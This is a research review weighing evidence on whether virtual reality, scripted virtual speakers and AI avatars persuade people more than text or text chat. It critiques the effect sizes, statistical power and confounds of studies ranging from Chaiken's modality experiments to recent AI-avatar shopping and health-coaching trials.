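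Studies that measure intentions and behaviour in the same people are better evidence of a gap between the two. Zimmermann and colleagues cite an experiment by Walewijns and colleagues in which a headset video about clean water increased people's intentions to donate but not their donations. Nikolaou describes another experiment in which people who watched a film in virtual reality reported stronger intentions to eat less meat than people who watched it on a flat display. But both groups chose meat when the researchers then offered them a choice of food.

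In an experiment by Ahn and colleagues with 47 students, some participants cut down a virtual tree while others read a description of the same thing. The two groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they believed that their own actions affect the environment, but those who had cut down the tree used fewer napkins to clean up spilled water. Questionnaires can therefore understate an effect as well as exaggerate it.

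Nikolaou points out that most of the environmental studies measured easy actions, such as saving a napkin, and that only the meat experiment tested something more demanding. If immersion mainly affects easy actions, an avatar in a headset might get more people to sign a petition for a road charge without getting them to leave their cars at home.

The results for real donations are mixed. Kristofferson and colleagues found that people gave more after watching in a headset than on a flat screen, but two other studies in the review by Zimmermann and colleagues found no significant difference between a headset and less immersive formats. Gürerk and Kasulke found that more people donated, and they gave more, after a headset video than after a written appeal, but donations did not differ significantly between the headset and a flat screen on which viewers could turn the picture. The flat video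 may have provided most of the gain over text in that experiment.

### A campaign in four formats

Zimmermann and colleagues compared text, audio, flat video and a headset in one experiment, which few studies do. They chose documentaries whose narration told the whole story, so people who read or heard it received the same information as those who watched. This makes their study a fairly direct test of what pictures and immersion add to an appeal.

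The headset did not significantly increase any of the outcomes. Intentions to help protect the environment averaged 5.22 out of 7 in the headset group and 4.82 in the text group. Participants also said what donation to Greenpeace would be justified, without having to give any money. Their answers averaged €50.47 in the headset group and €50.41 in the text group.

With only 32 people in each group, the study could reliably detect a difference between two formats only if d was about 0.7 or more. The difference in intentions between the headset and text groups was roughly d = 0.4, in line with the averages from the meta-analyses, but it could be due to chance.

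The indirect effect through absorption in the story was about 0.10 points on the seven-point scale of environmental intentions for each step from text to audio, then to flat video, then to the headset. An indirect effect can exist without a detectable overall effect, for instance if the headset also distracts people, which cancels out the gain. The link between absorption and intentions is also only a correlation.

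Campaign films also make it hard to tell which kind of presence matters, because a headset can make both the place and the people in it feel closer. Yoo and Drumwright, in a study that Zimmermann and colleagues cite, linked the headset's effect on donation intentions to social presence. Nikolaou designed an experiment on charitable giving to separate the two kinds of presence, using software to remove the people from a 360-degree scene while leaving the place intact. A study of AI avatars could use the same method by having the AI speak in an identical virtual room with and without a visible body.

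### How far the averages can be trusted

Published studies may exaggerate the effect, because researchers and journals are less likely to publish experiments that show no effect. Nikolaou checked for this with Egger's test, a standard test of whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, as they tend to when null results go unpublished. The test showed no sign of bias (p = 0.50), though with 24 samples it could miss a moderate amount. Nikolaou's search also covered dissertations and preprints.

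Canet and Marin-Garcia used only journal articles. They also had to leave out some outcomes because the original researchers had not reported the figures, in at least two cases because the result was not significant. Omissions like these raise the average. The lower figure for newer studies is consistent with early studies having overstated the effect, but the difference is small and the newer studies also covered different productions.

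In 43 of the 85 studies, the participants were students aged 18 to 25, and the average effect was 0.42. The nine studies of the general public had an average effect of 0.29, which was not statistically significant. Canet and Marin-Garcia take this as a reason to doubt that the results apply more widely. The doubt is fair, but their p-value implies a confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the effect on the general public could be zero or larger than the effect on students.

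The averages also describe people who had only just taken off the headset. Canet and Marin-Garcia excluded measurements from days or weeks later, and Nikolaou's estimate uses only the first measurement after the message. A few studies in Nikolaou's review followed people for longer. Herrera and colleagues compared a virtual-reality experience of homelessness with a written story that asked readers to take a homeless person's perspective. Over eight weeks, the improvement in attitudes faded less in the virtual-reality group. In another study, Israelis who had seen an encounter with soldiers from a Palestinian couple's viewpoint still showed similar effects five months later. These results show that an effect can last, but there are too few studies to tell how often it does.

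Novelty is harder to rule out. Nikolaou found that studies rarely accounted for participants' familiarity with virtual reality, even though many listed novelty as a possible influence on their results. Someone used to watching videos may be trying a headset for the first time, and may enjoy it for that reason. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect this happened in their experiment. The headset group reported more positive emotion than the other groups but no more negative emotion, even though the films were about plastic waste, melting ice and the destruction of the Amazon rainforest.

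## Did scripted virtual speakers persuade better than text?

Scripted virtual speakers can change people's attitudes, but the best-known experiments on them compared one speaker with another rather than with text. Most of the evidence comparing speakers with text comes from experiments that used recordings of real people. In those experiments, which medium persuaded better depended on how hard the message was to follow and whether the audience liked the speaker. The largest ones, which tested political messages, found video only slightly more persuasive than text.

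### Easy and difficult messages

In 1934 Wilke reported an experiment in which students heard a ten-minute speech in person, heard it over a loudspeaker or read it. The topics included war, birth control and God. Attitudes moved most after the live speech and least after the printed one, but none of the average shifts was statistically reliable. Chaiken (1975) reviewed this and similar studies in *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change* and found the case for speech weaker than earlier reviewers had claimed. In research on comprehension, readers usually understood more than listeners, especially when the material was hard.

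The psychologist William McGuire suggested that to be persuaded by a message, people have to take it in (reception) and then accept what they have taken in (yielding). Suppose that readers of a simple case for a road charge take in 90% of the arguments and accept 40% of those, while viewers of a video also take in 90% but accept 50%. The readers accept 36% of all the arguments and the viewers 45%. If the case is harder, readers may still take in 80% but viewers only 50%. With the same acceptance rates, the readers now accept 32% and the viewers 25%, so text is more persuasive even though viewers still accept a larger share of what they take in.

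Chaiken tested this idea on 252 students, who judged a dispute over a cancelled Christmas bonus. An amateur actor, playing a law student, argued that the company owed its workers nothing. Students watched him on video, heard a recording or had seven minutes to read a transcript. The speech had two versions, an easy one with about 20 words per sentence and a difficult one that made the same points in sentences of about 30 words and with rarer vocabulary, such as "wage accretion" for "wage increase". The table shows how far each group's opinions differed, on a 15-point scale, from those of 47 students who received no speech.

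| Format | Easy message | Difficult message | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2.9 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Audio | 3.8 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Video | 4.8 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

The effect of the format depended on the difficulty of the message (p < 0.001). Chaiken's test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, which would make video more persuasive than writing for the easy message (d of roughly 0.6) and less persuasive for the difficult one (d of roughly 0.5). Each figure is based on 42 students, and neither gap passed the strict 1% test that Chaiken applied to pairs of groups. Averaged over the two messages, writing and video were almost equal. An experiment that compares an AI avatar with text chat could likewise find no difference because it mixes easy arguments with hard ones.

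The evidence for reception was stronger than the evidence for yielding. Viewers and listeners found the difficult message harder to understand than readers did, and they tended to remember less of it. But viewers listed no fewer objections than readers, and readers, who had never seen the speaker, rated him as more expert than viewers did. Chaiken therefore could not show why video did better with the easy message.

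The actor also gave each speech twice, once with a confident voice and posture and once hesitantly, and students noticed the difference. Among those who saw or heard him, the confident version shifted opinions by about 0.6 points more (d of roughly 0.2), a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from confident delivery.

Chaiken and Eagly reported the same pattern in 1976. Stiff and Mongeau (2016), in *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings*, attribute the result for difficult messages to readers' ability to reread passages. Whether a message is difficult depends partly on who receives it. In a study of news that they also describe, people with no more than a high-school education remembered more from television, while people with advanced degrees remembered more from print.

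### Liked and disliked speakers

In two experiments from the 1970s that Stiff and Mongeau describe, live and video messages drew more attention to the source than written messages did. The added attention increased persuasion when people trusted the source and reduced it when they didn't.

According to Skalski and Tamborini's *Vividness, Social Presence, and Persuasion* (2005), Chaiken and Eagly found in 1983 that a likeable speaker persuaded more on video and audio than in print, while an unlikeable one persuaded more in print. Stiff and Mongeau, in their account, group audio with print instead. The disagreement matters for AI avatars because, if a voice is enough to make likeability affect persuasion, the face may add little.

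An experiment with a mobile-phone advertisement supports the first account. In *Effects of Mode of Presentation on the Influence of Source Characteristics* (2006), female students learned something good or bad about the advertisement's source, then either heard the advertisement on tape or read it, without seeing a face in either case. The source's likeability had more influence on those who listened, while expertise had more influence on those who read.

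Chaiken (1980) found that likeability influenced readers who had a small personal stake in the issue but not those with a large one. A friendly avatar might therefore gain more support for a road charge from people who never drive into the city than from those who would have to pay it.

Skalski and Tamborini repeated the 1983 design with three screen sizes. Their 152 students first read an interview in which an administrator either praised or criticised their university. They then either read his case for changing the academic calendar or watched him make it on a 10-, 20- or 50-inch screen. The speaker was a real man on film, and the experiment had no voice-only condition.

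Skalski and Tamborini expected a more vivid format to help the liked speaker. It did make students pay more attention to him (a coefficient of 0.50 from print up to the largest screen). But students who paid him more attention had fewer favourable thoughts about his proposal (−0.35) and more unfavourable thoughts about him (0.46). One student wrote, "The bags under his eyes bugged me." Those two kinds of thought predicted attitudes with coefficients of 0.29 and −0.26. Multiplying along each route and adding the results gives

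(0.50 × −0.35 × 0.29) + (0.50 × 0.46 × −0.26) ≈ −0.11.

A larger picture made even the liked speaker slightly less persuasive by these routes. The estimate leaves out links that were not significant, each combination of speaker and format had only 19 students, and every link after the first is only a correlation.

In the same data, however, students who felt that the liked speaker was in the room with them had more favourable thoughts about his proposal (0.31). Larger screens did not increase that feeling about him (0.03), but a headset might. Larger screens did increase the feeling that the disliked speaker was in the room, and students who felt this more strongly had fewer favourable thoughts.

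Developers can give an avatar a pleasant manner and appearance, so the results for likeable speakers are probably more relevant. But some people distrust AI in general, and a face may draw their attention to a source they already dislike.

### Political video against transcripts

The experiments by Chaiken (1975) and by Skalski and Tamborini each used one speaker and one topic, so their results could reflect that speaker or topic. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) tested 72 messages in two experiments. Participants each received a selection of messages, drawn from 48 political advertisements in one experiment (4,266 Americans) and from 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19 in the other (3,343 Americans). For each message, people were randomly assigned to watch the video, read a transcript that also described the pictures,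 or see nothing. The table gives the results in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Political advertisements | Covid-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Video against text: belief that the event happened | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Video against text: agreement with the message | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Video against text: willingness to share it | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Video against text: interest in learning more | 0.01 | 0.01 |
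| Text against no message: agreement with the message | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Video was noticeably better than text at convincing people that an event was real, for example that Senator Bernie Sanders had called for free public college. It was only slightly better at making them agree with him. The first advantage matters little for an AI avatar, because nobody needs video evidence that the AI produced the words it is speaking.

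An advantage of 0.1 standard deviations would be about two points of agreement on the 100-point road-charge scale used earlier, which has a standard deviation of 20. A simple experiment needs nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Most laboratory studies of speakers had a few dozen, so their failure to find an overall difference between text and video is only weak evidence that there is none.

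A gain of 0.1 is small, but so was the effect of the transcripts. For the political advertisements, reading the transcript raised agreement by 0.07 compared with seeing nothing, and watching the video added another 0.08, roughly doubling the effect. These results leave open whether a face and voice add a fixed amount or multiply the effect of the words. The difference would matter for an AI whose arguments are already very persuasive, because a fixed gain would add little to their effect while a multiplied one would add a lot.

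Wittenberg and colleagues suspect that their experiments overstate the advantage of video, because they compared it with transcripts, which are duller than articles written to persuade readers. The advantage varied little between messages or kinds of people, and they found no sign of the reversal that Chaiken saw with difficult messages. However, the experiments used advertisements and popular clips, which are made for easy viewing, so they may not have included anything as hard to follow as Chaiken's speech.

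The videos also included music, editing and footage of events, which may have produced some of the gain. Wittenberg and colleagues could not say which features mattered, and they had no voice-only condition. Wittenberg's later thesis, *Is the Medium Still the Message?* (2023), extended the work to eight experiments with more than 20,000 adults. Video again changed attitudes only marginally more than transcripts did. In one experiment, the effects of both were still visible several days later.

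### Virtual speakers against other speakers

In *Can a Virtual Cat Persuade You?* (2006), Zanbaka, Goolkasian and Hodges had people listen to a persuasive message from a real man or woman, a virtual man or woman, or a non-human virtual character. The non-human characters looked like either a cat or an ogre, according to *Is Two Better than One?* (2019), a paper on persuasive robots. The virtual speakers changed attitudes as much as the real ones did, and listeners rated them more favourably.

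Every participant in the experiment watched a speaker, so there was no text-only group for comparison. The result could mean that virtual bodies persuade as well as real ones, or that the argument alone persuaded people, in which case text would have worked just as well. A small advantage for the real people could also have gone undetected.

Men in this experiment were more persuaded by female speakers, and women by male ones, whether the speaker was real or virtual. A much larger recent experiment gives some reason to doubt that companies could generally make avatars more persuasive by choosing their gender to suit the user. *The Sound of Persuasion* describes AI callers that tried to change the political views of 4,300 people by phone, in either a male or a female voice. The gender of the voice made no overall difference. Female voices were somewhat less persuasive when they argued for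 positions that clashed with stereotypes about women, so the better choice of voice may depend on the topic.

Guadagno, Blascovich and colleagues (2007), in *Virtual humans and persuasion*, studied behavioural realism, which is how closely a character acts like a real person, for instance in its gaze, gestures and facial expressions. More realistic behaviour made the character more persuasive, but the effect depended on the gender of both the character and the listener. Oh and colleagues report that it also increased social presence in both experiments. Because the experiments compared more and less realistic behaviour, they show that a stiff character can lose some of the benefit of having a body, but not whether even the more realistic character would have persuaded better than text.

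Behaviour seems to matter more than appearance, at least for social presence. In most of the studies that Oh and colleagues list, a character felt more socially present when it looked people in the eye, moved or responded. The three studies that tested photographic realism found no effect, though another found that filmed people produced more social presence than drawn ones. This fits the success of Zanbaka's non-human speakers and suggests that a detailed face adds little to an AI avatar if its eyes and expressions don't follow the conversation.

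Skalski and Tamborini (2007) used a virtual speaker with a health message to study how social presence contributes to persuasion when people can interact with the source. Oh and colleagues report that the interactive version produced more social presence than the non-interactive one. This is the closest of the three studies to a conversation with an AI, but like the other two, it compares versions of a character, so it can't show whether adding a character to a text chat makes the chat more persuasive.

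None of these three comparisons isolates the effect of the voice, and a virtual speaker's voice can make people trust it less. In an experiment with 79 people, Tiffany Do and colleagues gave a virtual speaker either a human voice or one of two synthetic ones (*A New Uncanny Valley?*, 2022). Both men and women trusted the speaker less with the more advanced synthetic voice than with the human one, and men also trusted it less with the standard synthetic voice. Listeners may therefore distrust a virtual speaker because of its voice rather than its body.

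### Who people think is in control

Older virtual speakers also raised the question of whether people respond differently when they think a person controls the character. The psychologist Jim Blascovich and colleagues proposed the threshold model of social influence as an answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* that, in this model, a character's social influence depends on both who people believe controls it and how realistically it behaves. A character that people take for a computer program has to behave more realistically to have the same influence as one they take for a person.

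In a hypothetical example where realism is scored from 0 to 10, a character might need at least 2 to influence people who think a person controls it, but at least 7 to influence people who think a program does. The model then predicts that this belief matters only when the character scores at least 2 but less than 7.

| Realism of behaviour | Influence if people believe a person is in control | Influence if people believe a program is in control | Does belief matter? |
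|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 9 | Yes | Yes | No |

According to the main rival theory, the media equation, people react to social cues in much the same way whatever they believe about the source. If so, every entry in the last column should be "No".

Fox and colleagues (2015) tested the two theories in *Avatars Versus Agents*, a meta-analysis of experiments that varied whether people thought a human or a computer controlled a character. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found that characters had more social influence when people believed a human controlled them. This counts against the simplest form of the media equation but does not settle the matter, because individual experiments have had conflicting results. One by von der Pütten and colleagues found no evidence that this belief affected how people judged or responded to a character, though the character's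 behaviour affected both.

Another result from the meta-analysis is harder for the threshold model to explain. In many experiments, the same kind of controller runs the character in both conditions, and only what the researchers tell participants differs. Participants' beliefs about who was in control made more difference when a real person secretly controlled both characters than when a program did. Under the model, realistic behaviour should make belief less important, and a real person should behave more realistically than the programs of the time.

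The model can still explain this if the programs behaved so poorly that neither character reached its threshold, as in the first row of the table, while the human-run characters fell in the middle row. People may also not have believed the researchers when told that a clumsy program was a person, so the intended difference in belief never arose. But a model is difficult to refute if its thresholds can be set wherever the results require. To test it properly, researchers would have to measure realism separately and then vary it over a wide range.

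Social influence also covers more than persuasion, and experiments in this field measure outcomes such as gaze, heart rate, liking and social presence. Fox and colleagues found that believing a human controlled the character had larger effects in competitive or cooperative tasks than in neutral ones, and listening to a speech about road charges is probably closer to a neutral task. In a more recent meta-analysis of virtual-reality experiments, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to Felnhofer and colleagues, people felt more social presence with characters they believed were human-controlled and judged them more favourably, but their behaviour did not reliably differ. This belief may therefore make people like a character more without making them more likely to do what it asks.

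Zhang and colleagues' own experiment suggests that people can respond to a character's behaviour without revising their belief about what it is. Wearing headsets, 24 participants each interviewed four virtual women. An experimenter controlled the characters, either live or by playing recorded answers, and in two of the interviews switched between these methods partway through without the participants' knowledge. Participants' judgements of whether a person or a computer was in control depended strongly on what they had heard at the start, and Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that the switch changed those judgements. But participants generally liked the characters more, and felt more co-presence, when live control came later in the interview and lasted longer. Zhang and colleagues did not try to persuade anyone, and the "computer" was a set of recordings of the same person, so the experiment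 provides little evidence about modern AI.

Users of today's AI avatars usually know that they are talking to a program, as do users of text chat. Belief is then the same in both conditions, so under the threshold model only differences in behaviour matter. The model predicts that a body will help only if it lifts the AI over the higher threshold that applies to known programs. A text chatbot that understands what users write and answers their objections may already be over that threshold, while a scripted speaker with a lifelike face may fall short because it cannot reply.

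### What a script cannot test

In the older experiments, the most robust advantage of text was that people could reread difficult passages. A listener who can interrupt to ask what "accretion" means has less need to reread. Conversation could therefore remove much of the disadvantage that Chaiken found for speakers with difficult messages, while keeping whatever made video more persuasive with easy ones.

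Wittenberg and colleagues compared a video with a transcript, neither of which could reply to the audience. A text chat can rephrase an argument and respond to the reader's particular doubts, which may increase persuasion by far more than the 0.1 standard deviations that pictures and sound added to political messages. Language models have since made it possible to build virtual characters that talk freely, such as the virtual-reality health advisers of Lim, Schmälzle and Bente (2024), so experiments can compare an avatar with a text chat when both are able to reply.

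## Do AI avatars persuade more than text chat?

The best evidence that AI avatars persuade more than text chat is a single experiment in which people who spoke with an avatar chose greener products than people who typed to a chatbot. The avatars did not make people more willing to donate, and they had both a voice and a face, while the chatbot had neither. Smaller experiments have found no clear difference in persuasion, but they probably had too few participants to detect a difference of the size found in the first experiment.

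### Greener shopping

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn randomly assigned 576 American adults to six groups of about 95. Four groups spoke with an avatar: a beluga whale, an unnamed woman, or a likeness of either the climate activist Greta Thunberg or the actor Emma Watson. A fifth typed to a text chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. The conversations were about sustainable consumption, especially packaging, and lasted at least five minutes.

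Everyone did a shopping task before and after. On a screen, they chose between two products at the same price in each of four categories: fruit, snacks, shampoo and soap. One product in each pair had less packaging, and a person's score was how many of these they chose, from 0 to 4. Nobody spent money or received the products.

The fairest comparison of an avatar with text is between the unnamed woman and the chatbot, because both had an ordinary persona, the same facts about packaging and parallel instructions. The researchers gave the whale and the two celebrities their own persuasive strategies, so those avatars might have beaten the chatbot because of what they said. The table shows the differences between groups, adjusted for people's earlier scores and characteristics, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

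| Group | Greener products, against no conversation | Greener products, against text chat | Green attitudes (1 to 7), against text chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text chat | 0.00 (−0.28 to 0.28) | | |
| Unnamed woman | 0.40 (0.14 to 0.66) | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.67) | 0.11 (−0.08 to 0.29) |
| Emma Watson | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.50 (0.22 to 0.80) | 0.20 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Greta Thunberg | 0.61 (0.34 to 0.88) | 0.60 (0.32 to 0.89) | 0.27 (0.06 to 0.48) |
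| Beluga whale | 0.49 (0.22 to 0.76) | 0.51 (0.23 to 0.80) | 0.41 (0.25 to 0.59) |

The unnamed woman's advantage of 0.40 products is about ten percentage points per choice. If chatbot users picked the greener product 65% of the time, her users would pick it 75% of the time. The true advantage could plausibly be from 3 to 17 points. The width of that interval implies that adjusted scores had a standard deviation of about one product, so the effect is roughly d = 0.4. That is about four times the advantage of video over transcripts in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments on political messages, although choosing a shampoo is very different from agreeing with a political message.

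All four avatars beat the chatbot, but these results are not independent, because every avatar was compared with the same 95 chatbot users. If those users scored low by chance, every avatar would look good. This is less likely because the group without a conversation scored about the same as the chatbot group. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn preregistered the question of whether avatars would do better than the other conditions, but not these particular comparisons, so they label the comparisons supplementary.

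### A weak chatbot

The chatbot had no detectable effect on the shopping task. On average, people who used it chose 0.62 more of the greener products the second time, while people who had no conversation chose 0.57 more. Both groups had answered a long questionnaire about the environment, so they may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

The chatbot's poor result is surprising because language models have changed both opinions and actions in large text-only trials. It may have done poorly partly because it hardly argued. Its instructions allowed it to compare refills with new bottles once, when relevant, and to give figures only when asked. It mostly asked questions, such as whether the user ever thought about packaging. An automated classifier found prompts to reflect in 84% of the chatbot's three-message stretches and in 72% of the unnamed woman's.

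The avatar had parallel instructions, so the comparison was still reasonably fair, but the text chatbot it beat argued only mildly. The experiment does not show whether a text chatbot that argued hard for greener products would have closed the gap, or whether an avatar that argued just as hard would have kept its lead.

The percentages also suggest that the two conversations differed in content. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the chatbot's replies, while the spoken sessions ran on a platform from the voice company ElevenLabs, so the avatar may have made slightly different points even with parallel instructions. Most people also speak faster than they type, so five minutes of speaking probably included more discussion of packaging than five minutes of typing.

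### What the avatars did not change

The unnamed woman had no significant advantage over the chatbot on green attitudes. The other three avatars did, and the whale's was the largest, but those three also had different scripts. The whale spoke as a victim of climate change, telling one participant, "The water itself feels different now, warmer than when I was a young whale." The classifier found first-person testimony like this in 55% of the whale's three-message stretches and 2% of the chatbot's. In their written feedback, 22 of the 97 people who met the whale mentioned affected animals, ecosystems or the whale's point of view.

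Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn did not test a text chatbot that claimed to be a whale, so nobody knows how much of their AI whale's effect on attitudes came from its voice and picture and how much from its story.

The researchers also asked people what share of a bonus payment they would pledge to a climate cause. Compared with having no conversation, the estimated effects of the five AI conditions ranged from a fall of 2.3 percentage points to a rise of 1.4, and none was statistically significant. Willingness to share climate information also barely changed. No group differed significantly from the no-conversation group in support for climate policies, the measure closest to support for a road charge.

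The avatars may have affected only the decision they had just discussed, or only decisions that cost nothing. The greener shampoo was the same price as the other one, whereas a pledge to donate at least implied giving up money. Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes and actions can respond differently to the same AI, so one measure could change without the others, although choosing between pictures of two shampoos is a weak measure of action.

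People may also have tried to please the avatar. Someone who has just told a friendly voice that they will try refills may feel awkward about choosing the plastic bottle a minute later, even if they would buy it in a shop. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn accept that speaking could have created more of this pressure than typing, or led people to rehearse the "right" answer more. The group that had no conversation also improved, which shows that people's choices shifted easily.

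Greater trust does not seem to explain the result. People rated the unnamed woman and the chatbot as equally credible, at 4.69 out of 7, on a scale covering attractiveness, trustworthiness and expertise. The Thunberg avatar had the largest advantage over the chatbot on the shopping task but scored only 4.74. Credibility statistically accounted for some of the advantage only for the whale, which scored 5.32, and even there it explained only about a quarter. If people had relied on a shortcut such as "this speaker seems trustworthy", the more persuasive avatars should have had higher ratings.

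### Two months later

About two months later, 287 of the 576 participants returned and did the shopping task again. Only the whale group clearly outscored the group without a conversation, by 0.66 products (0.22 to 1.10). The difference was 0.26 for the unnamed woman's group (−0.24 to 0.76) and −0.05 for the chatbot group (−0.50 to 0.40). No group had significantly greener attitudes than the group without a conversation.

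These estimates put the unnamed woman about 0.3 products ahead of the chatbot, not far below her original lead of 0.40. But with about 50 people left in each group, the difference could easily be zero, so it's unclear whether her advantage lasted.

The whale's apparent lasting effect is also doubtful. Its scores did not differ significantly from the average of the other three avatars (p = 0.056). Among the people who returned, its group averaged 2.86 products right after the first conversation and 3.24 two months later. The effect of one short chat would not normally grow over time. Participants could have had another conversation in August 2026, between the two measurements, but a software fault left complete records of that session for only 142 people. The follow-up therefore measures the combined effect of one or two conversations.

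Half the participants dropped out, but the return rate was similar across groups, at between 46% and 55%. The dropout is therefore less of a problem for comparing the groups than for applying the results to other people. Those who returned were older, more conscientious and more agreeable than those who didn't, and agreeable people may be easier to persuade.

### Body or voice?

The avatars' advantage could have come from the voice, the body or both. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn used static pictures in the interface for their shopping experiment, so participants apparently looked at a still portrait while a live voice spoke. If so, the experiment provides no evidence about eye contact, gestures or moving lips, and older research on scripted virtual speakers suggests that the benefits of a body come from these features.

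Albrecht and colleagues tested a very similar setup under a different name. Their "voice" version of a participant's future self paired a still portrait with a synthetic voice cloned from a recording of the participant. Their text version also showed a portrait, and their avatar version animated the portrait so that the face and lips moved with the speech. Comparing the three versions therefore comes close to separating the effect of the voice from that of the moving face.

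The main outcome was future self-continuity, or how connected people feel to the person they will become. The researchers compared the three versions with a control group who spoke to a neutral voice that did not play their future self. The table shows each version's adjusted advantage over the control group, in points on the questionnaire scales.

| Version | Connection with future self | Vividness of future self |
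|---|---|---|
| Text with a still portrait | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Voice with a still portrait | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Voice with a moving face | 0.74 | 1.08 |

All three versions did better than the control, with no significant differences between them. The moving face did not increase the sense of connection beyond what the voice already provided. It may have made the future self slightly more vivid, but the 0.2-point gap is smaller than the standard error of each vividness estimate.

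If an avatar's true advantage over text were d = 0.4, as in the shopping task, a comparison with 23 people per group would have had about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. The smaller experiment's null result therefore does not contradict the other experiment's result and should not lower our estimate by much.

The study also did not measure persuasion directly. Participants rated how persuasive the conversation was, and these ratings did not differ significantly across the four groups (p = 0.20). But the AI did not argue for a specific claim that participants could accept or reject. An AI that speaks as someone's future self is also an unusual source, and people may respond so strongly to the details of their own lives that the format matters less.

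Albrecht and colleagues conclude that how compelling an interaction feels matters far more than the form it takes. Part of their evidence is that people who rated the conversation as more persuasive also gained more connection with their future selves (r = 0.39). That correlation is not enough to support such a strong conclusion. People who felt moved by the conversation may have answered both sets of questions more positively, and the comparison between forms was too imprecise to show that form matters little.

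The evidence on voice alone is similarly thin. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's language model GPT-5 argued against people's existing views on claims such as "Social media are making people stupid." Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before, during and after the conversation. The beliefs of the 24 people who spoke aloud and heard the replies (p = 0.002) and the 32 who typed (p < 0.001) both moved further in the AI's direction than those of a control group who discussed an unrelated topic.

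The smaller p-value for text does not show that text persuaded people more than audio did. Moore and colleagues compared each group with a control group that, judging by the reported totals, had only nine people. A direct comparison of the 24 listeners with the 32 typists could reliably detect only a difference of nearly d = 0.8 or more. The listeners also saw a transcript, which removed the main disadvantage of speech, that people can't reread the arguments.

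Research on outcomes other than persuasion gives no strong reason to expect voice to have a large effect. Hamada and Gu cite a four-week randomised trial that compared text with two kinds of voice and found that the format did not significantly affect loneliness or how much people socialised. Voice could still make a chatbot more persuasive without making people less lonely.

### Inside a headset

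In *Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality*, Lim, Schmälzle and Bente (2024) had 60 people chat with an AI coach run by GPT-4. Forty wore a headset and spoke with a life-sized figure in a virtual living room. The other twenty typed to a coach that had a name but no face or voice. Each person had two conversations of about five minutes, one to get to know the coach and one about nutrition and health.

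The headset group reported more presence of every kind, but some differences were much larger than others. The d values below are calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations.

| Feeling, rated from 1 to 5 | Headset | Text chat | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial presence | 3.57 | 2.35 | 1.7 |
| Co-presence | 3.49 | 2.58 | 1.2 |
| Social presence | 3.16 | 2.81 | 0.6 |

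Replacing text chat with an avatar in a headset thus created a strong sense of shared place but only a moderate sense of connection. Part of the gap may come from the questionnaire's wording, which suits a headset better than a chat window. Even so, the pattern is what we would expect from earlier research on headsets.

After the conversations, the researchers offered participants a snack, supposedly as thanks, and recorded whether they took nuts or fruit snacks rather than cookies or sugary crackers. This was a good measure of behaviour because participants did not know it was part of the experiment. However, the published 2024 tests compare headset users only with one another, not with text users, to see whether it mattered if the coach was the same gender as the user. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite a later version of the study as showing that embodiment did not reliably lead to healthier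 choices.

Such a comparison would probably not have settled the matter anyway. With 40 people in one group and 20 in the other, the study could reliably detect only a difference of nearly 40 percentage points or more in the share choosing a healthy snack. Lim and colleagues showed only an effect on presence, though they write that their findings show embodiment to be a crucial factor in AI's influence on behaviour.

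The headset did show where people looked. According to the fitted model, men looked at a female coach for about 72% of the conversation but at a male coach for only about 49%, while women looked at a male coach for about 73%. Yet people did not like a coach of the opposite gender significantly more. They may have chosen healthier snacks after talking to one, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06), and the analysis included only 37 people. People may look at an avatar's face for longer without taking in more of what it says.

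The coaches were also fairly crude by current standards. They took several seconds to reply, looked slightly like comic characters and could not match their gestures to their words. A quicker and more expressive coach might have produced a stronger sense of connection, so these scores may understate the presence a headset can create today.

*Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* compares the two forms more cleanly, because both the avatar and the text chat appeared inside the headset. Each of the 21 participants browsed a virtual app store three times, first alone and then once with each version of an AI assistant that explained the apps' privacy policies. They asked the assistant nine follow-up questions on average.

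The researchers interviewed participants but report no measured difference in what people chose. Both versions led some participants to reject apps with poor privacy ratings. People rarely chose an app because its privacy was good, and they cared more about price, usefulness and looks.

Participants' preferences were split. Some found the avatar natural and engaging, but one "hated having someone stare", and others disliked having to listen at a fixed pace. The assistant also sometimes interrupted people when they paused to think. Several wanted to read the avatar's answers or go back over earlier ones, which they could do only in the text version. They were comparing three complicated policies and wanted a record, even though they could ask questions.

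A transcript beside the avatar would fix much of this. It would also make the avatar harder to compare with text chat, because any benefit might come from reading the transcript. That difficulty hardly matters to a designer who only wants people to understand a policy.

### When an AI face does worse than a human one

Two sets of experiments used recorded videos of AI-generated speakers. Neither included a text chat, so they cannot show whether avatars persuade more than text chat does. They do show how the choice of face, and the label attached to it, can change the effect of the same words.

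Wang, Wu and Ni (2026), in *The detachment of responsibility*, showed 211 people in China a short video that recommended screening for pancreatic cancer. The speaker was either a real man or an AI-generated double of him. On-screen text introduced him as an oncologist or a blogger, and he wore a white coat as the oncologist. The researchers told everyone that the human had written the message.

People who saw the double were less inclined to be screened than those who saw the man himself (5.44 against 5.80 out of 7, p = 0.002). The effect size (d) was about 0.4, as large as the unnamed woman's advantage over text in the shopping task but in the opposite direction. People also viewed the double as less responsible for the accuracy and consequences of what he said. This drop in perceived responsibility was nearly three times as large when he appeared as a doctor (coefficient −0.54) as when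 he appeared as a blogger (−0.19).

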